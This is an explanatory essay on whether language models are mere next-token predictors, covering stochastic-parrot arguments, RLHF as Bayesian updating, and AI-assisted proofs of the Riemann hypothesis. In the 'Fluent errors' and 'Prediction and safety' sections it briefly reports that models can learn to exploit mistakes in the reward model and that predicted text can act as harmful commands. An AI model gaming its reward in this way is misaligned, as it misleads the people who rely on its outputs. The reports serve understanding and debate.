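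Korbak and colleagues offer an interpretation that fits the reader's view better. They treat the base model as a prior belief about what a text will be and the reward as evidence, which makes the formula Bayes' rule for updating that belief. The trained model predicts what a text would be like if it came from the base model and had a high reward. You could call this prediction, but the developers' reward defines what the model predicts, and the predicted text may not exist anywhere. Korbak and colleagues describe their account as preliminary, and it doesn't yet explain some regularities researchers have measured in this kind of training.

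Piper and her reader therefore disagree more about the meaning of "predictor" than about the facts. The reader applies the word to anything that outputs next-token probabilities, while Piper applies it to a model whose only training was to match existing text.

### The stochastic parrot

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known version of the criticism. It describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". Its examples, such as BERT and GPT-3, came before the kind of post-training that chatbots now get.

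Bender and colleagues argued that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and that training text contains only the forms. People also use language to convey something to somebody, and they estimate what the other person knows. A model never had a listener in training, so its text has no such intention behind it. Bender and colleagues also argued that readers supply some of the coherence they find in the text. Readers are used to text with an author, so they imagine one and interpret the words accordingly.

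Their point about readers holds however capable a model becomes. But they also wrote that a model's text isn't based on "any model of the world", and this doesn't follow from training on form alone. Othello-GPT learned to track a board from only the names of squares, while the taxi models learned an incoherent map, so one has to examine each model.

Post-training also weakens the premise that models learn only from form. In an earlier paper, Bender and Koller accepted that a learner gets "partial grounding" if it sees what words do as well as the words, as with program code and its tests. In *Polly wants a better argument*, segyges replies that developers now train models on this kind of signal, including results from tests and theorem provers, and human ratings. This argument is convincing for code, where the reward depends on what the program does when it runs, but less convincing for a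 word like "grief", where the only check may be whether a rater liked the model's response.

The forum post *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* (2026) argues that the debate goes on because people use "stochastic parrot" for at least seven different claims, so a critic who loses on one can move to another. In simplified form, the claims and the post's verdicts are:

| Claim about language models | Verdict |
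|---|---|
| They only follow statistics about which token comes after which | Refuted |
| They lack the internal operations that reasoning requires | Increasingly hard to defend |
| Their skill is superficial and collapses on unfamiliar problems | Weakening as models improve |
| They can't revise beliefs, because their weights are fixed | Refuted |
| They can't answer for what they write | Still stands, as a claim about social status |
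| They have no goals | Refuted, if behaviour can decide it |
| They lack something that no test could detect | Impossible to refute |

The verdict on the first claim needs a qualification, because a model with a limited context window does choose each token based on a fixed number of preceding ones. This makes it a Markov chain, like an n-gram model. But it can't store counts for every long sequence, as an n-gram model does for short ones, so it has to calculate its probabilities in some more general way. The verdict on goals is more debatable than the post suggests, because behaviour that looks goal-directed can have several causes.

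The claim that models can't take responsibility for what they write doesn't depend on how well they perform. Bender and colleagues suggested asking whether a system, or the organization that runs it, is accountable for the truth of the system's output. A company can accept or refuse that responsibility without changing the model.

According to the same post, Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the 2021 paper, wrote in 2026 that AI systems, as distinct from the language models in them, don't count as stochastic parrots. She still defends the phrase as a way to keep people from treating software as human.

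### What training reveals about thinking

Scott Alexander takes up Piper's dispute with her readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He thinks that critics confuse the process that shapes a system with what the system does. He compares people and models at four levels:

| Level | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution selects for survival and reproduction | Companies design models |
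| Learning | The brain predicts what the senses will report next | The model predicts the next token |
| Thinking | A model of the world, steps in a calculation | Probably also a model of the world |
| Mechanism | Patterns of activity in neurons | Geometric patterns in vectors |

Alexander argues that a model trained to predict tokens need not contain anything like a guess about which token usually follows another. Similarly, evolution shaped the human brain for reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can even use that brain to choose celibacy. Alexander's example is the study of line breaks in Claude, where the task is to predict a token and the model solves it by counting and comparing.

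This is a strong objection to any argument that infers how a model works directly from how it was trained. The comparison with people is less secure, because the idea that brains learn mainly by predicting sensory input is a theory, and Alexander describes the resemblance to token prediction as close but not exact. His argument shows only that the training objective can't settle whether a given model has learned to think well.

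Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, disputes the resemblance. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), she writes that people actively seek information, intervene in the world and care about the consequences, whereas a language model is a passive predictor with no body and no desires of its own. She thinks the uneven abilities of AI systems probably come from the limits of language models. One system may solve advanced maths problems but fail at elementary ones, or write an authoritative-sounding summary of a book that doesn't exist.

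Mitchell's clearest example is a problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. In a study by Apple researchers, models did much worse on such problems when the text included an irrelevant detail, such as five of the kiwis being smaller than average. A program that had learned only the arithmetic would ignore the size of the fruit. The results she describes are from 2025, so they can't show how often the latest models make this mistake.

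Mitchell writes that the extra training makes chatbots more than "simply language models". She also reports that researchers disagree about how capable a system can become by learning to predict text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that predicting text well requires understanding the world, and that networks acquire this understanding. Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence. Both views are about training on language, so neither directly applies to a model that also learns from running code or using tools.

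Even though models can solve problems they have never seen, there is a reason to keep the training objective in mind. "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" and "Arthur Conan Doyle was born in Edinburgh" are both likely continuations of certain texts, and a base model's loss doesn't label one as fiction and the other as fact. The model may still represent the difference, since doing so helps it predict what comes next. But someone who remembers the objective will be less inclined to treat every fluent statement as a belief the model has checked.

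On this view, training on human ratings changes the question only slightly, from which words are likely to which likely words the raters would approve of. The argument is weaker for training on checked answers, because a test program checks whether code runs correctly, not whether anyone approves of it. The tools around the model also matter, since a chatbot that looks up a fact and corrects itself responds to evidence in a way that a model without such tools can't.

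### Proving what nobody had proved

Some critics argue that a language model can't do a particular task because it only predicts words. Such claims can be tested. According to a comment under *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, Bender and Koller once claimed that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". A harder task is proving a theorem that people had tried and failed to prove for more than a century.

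The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is roughly the claim that the number of primes up to n never differs from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of n. It is usually stated as the claim that certain numbers, called zeros, all lie on one line. In 2026, AI first proved a weaker version, that none of them lies more than 3/8 away from that line. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that this weaker version already had most of the full result's consequences for number theory.

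In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which includes the original hypothesis. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Aaronson's title was a joke about the phrase "stochastic parrots", but many readers on social media took it seriously.

A checked proof is a particularly clear test because its validity doesn't depend on who or what wrote it, or on whether the author was thinking or guessing. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. A statement B follows if both A and "A implies B" come before it. It is therefore wrong to claim that a system writing one token at a time can't prove a major open theorem.

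A reader's comment under Aaronson's post links to an announcement that a human mathematician may have proved the result some months earlier, in about 2% as many pages. Even if so, the models' proof isn't a copy of that one, because it is about fifty times as long.

Producing a proof this long almost certainly required checking and correcting along the way. If each of its 17.4 million lines independently had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected error, the whole proof would be valid only about once in 36 million attempts. The result shows what models can do with a proof checker, rather than in a single uninterrupted run of text.

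The result also does not show what a base model can do, because Anthropic's models have had extensive post-training. It refutes the claim that the form of a model's output limits what the model can do, but not the claim that training only on existing text does.

Whether the models understood the proof is a separate question. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which may take years. People also still do much of the judging in ordinary research. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) finds models useful for proofs and counterexamples but writes that they need "considerable supervision". When an argument looks promising, he asks two or three other models to find its flaws, then reads it critically himself.

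Duminil-Copin (2026), in *Care for a little more AI?*, considers the leading models "far better than I am in many mathematical tasks". He cites their encyclopedic knowledge of his field, whereas he sometimes struggles to remember his own proofs. One would expect such knowledge from training on huge amounts of text. He still questions whether mathematics should welcome a flood of AI proofs, but his doubt is about the purpose of mathematics, not what the models can do.

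### Fluent errors

A model's origin as a predictor helps explain some of its mistakes. GPT-2 wrote about an invented president in the style of a history textbook because the loss rewards whatever is likely in such a book, and a plausible false sentence can be more likely than a true one. The same training makes rare answers harder to get right than common ones, as in GPT-4's cipher errors. A model trained to match text also picks up the prejudices in it. Bender and colleagues cite a study that found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites in GPT-2's training data. Their warning about such material holds even if they were wrong about meaning.

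Post-training reduces these errors but does not remove their source. In the worked example, the model still gives the common wrong answer 24% of the time, and the wording of that answer may not show that it is wrong.

But rewards can also cause errors that prediction doesn't explain. Suppose the raters in the example believe the common wrong answer and reward it instead. Its probability then rises from 0.70 to 0.95, so the trained model is wrong more often than the base model. Korbak and colleagues warn that the network that supplies the reward only approximates what people want, and that models can learn to exploit its mistakes. They also cite two studies in which pairs of raters agreed only 68% and 72% of the time.

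### Prediction and safety

A system that only predicts words can still be harmful, because the words may be commands. Piper asked Claude to find a base model that would run on her computer, and within five minutes it had installed GPT-2. In another window, Claude read a screenshot of an error message and changed the code of a video game to fix the crash. A command that deletes a file has the same effect whether we call it a prediction or a decision. Even a pure predictor can produce harmful text if it continues a document whose author meant harm.

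Training with rewards doesn't show the opposite, that a model has dangerous aims of its own. The formula describes which replies become more likely, and a model can give those replies for many reasons. Another of Piper's readers similarly complains that some people treat the failure of the parrot argument as proof that superintelligence will arrive within five or ten years. Piper agrees that one can reject the phrase and still doubt that AI will transform the labour market. To judge whether a particular model is safe, people need to know what it does when it has tools, permissions and a reason to misuse them.
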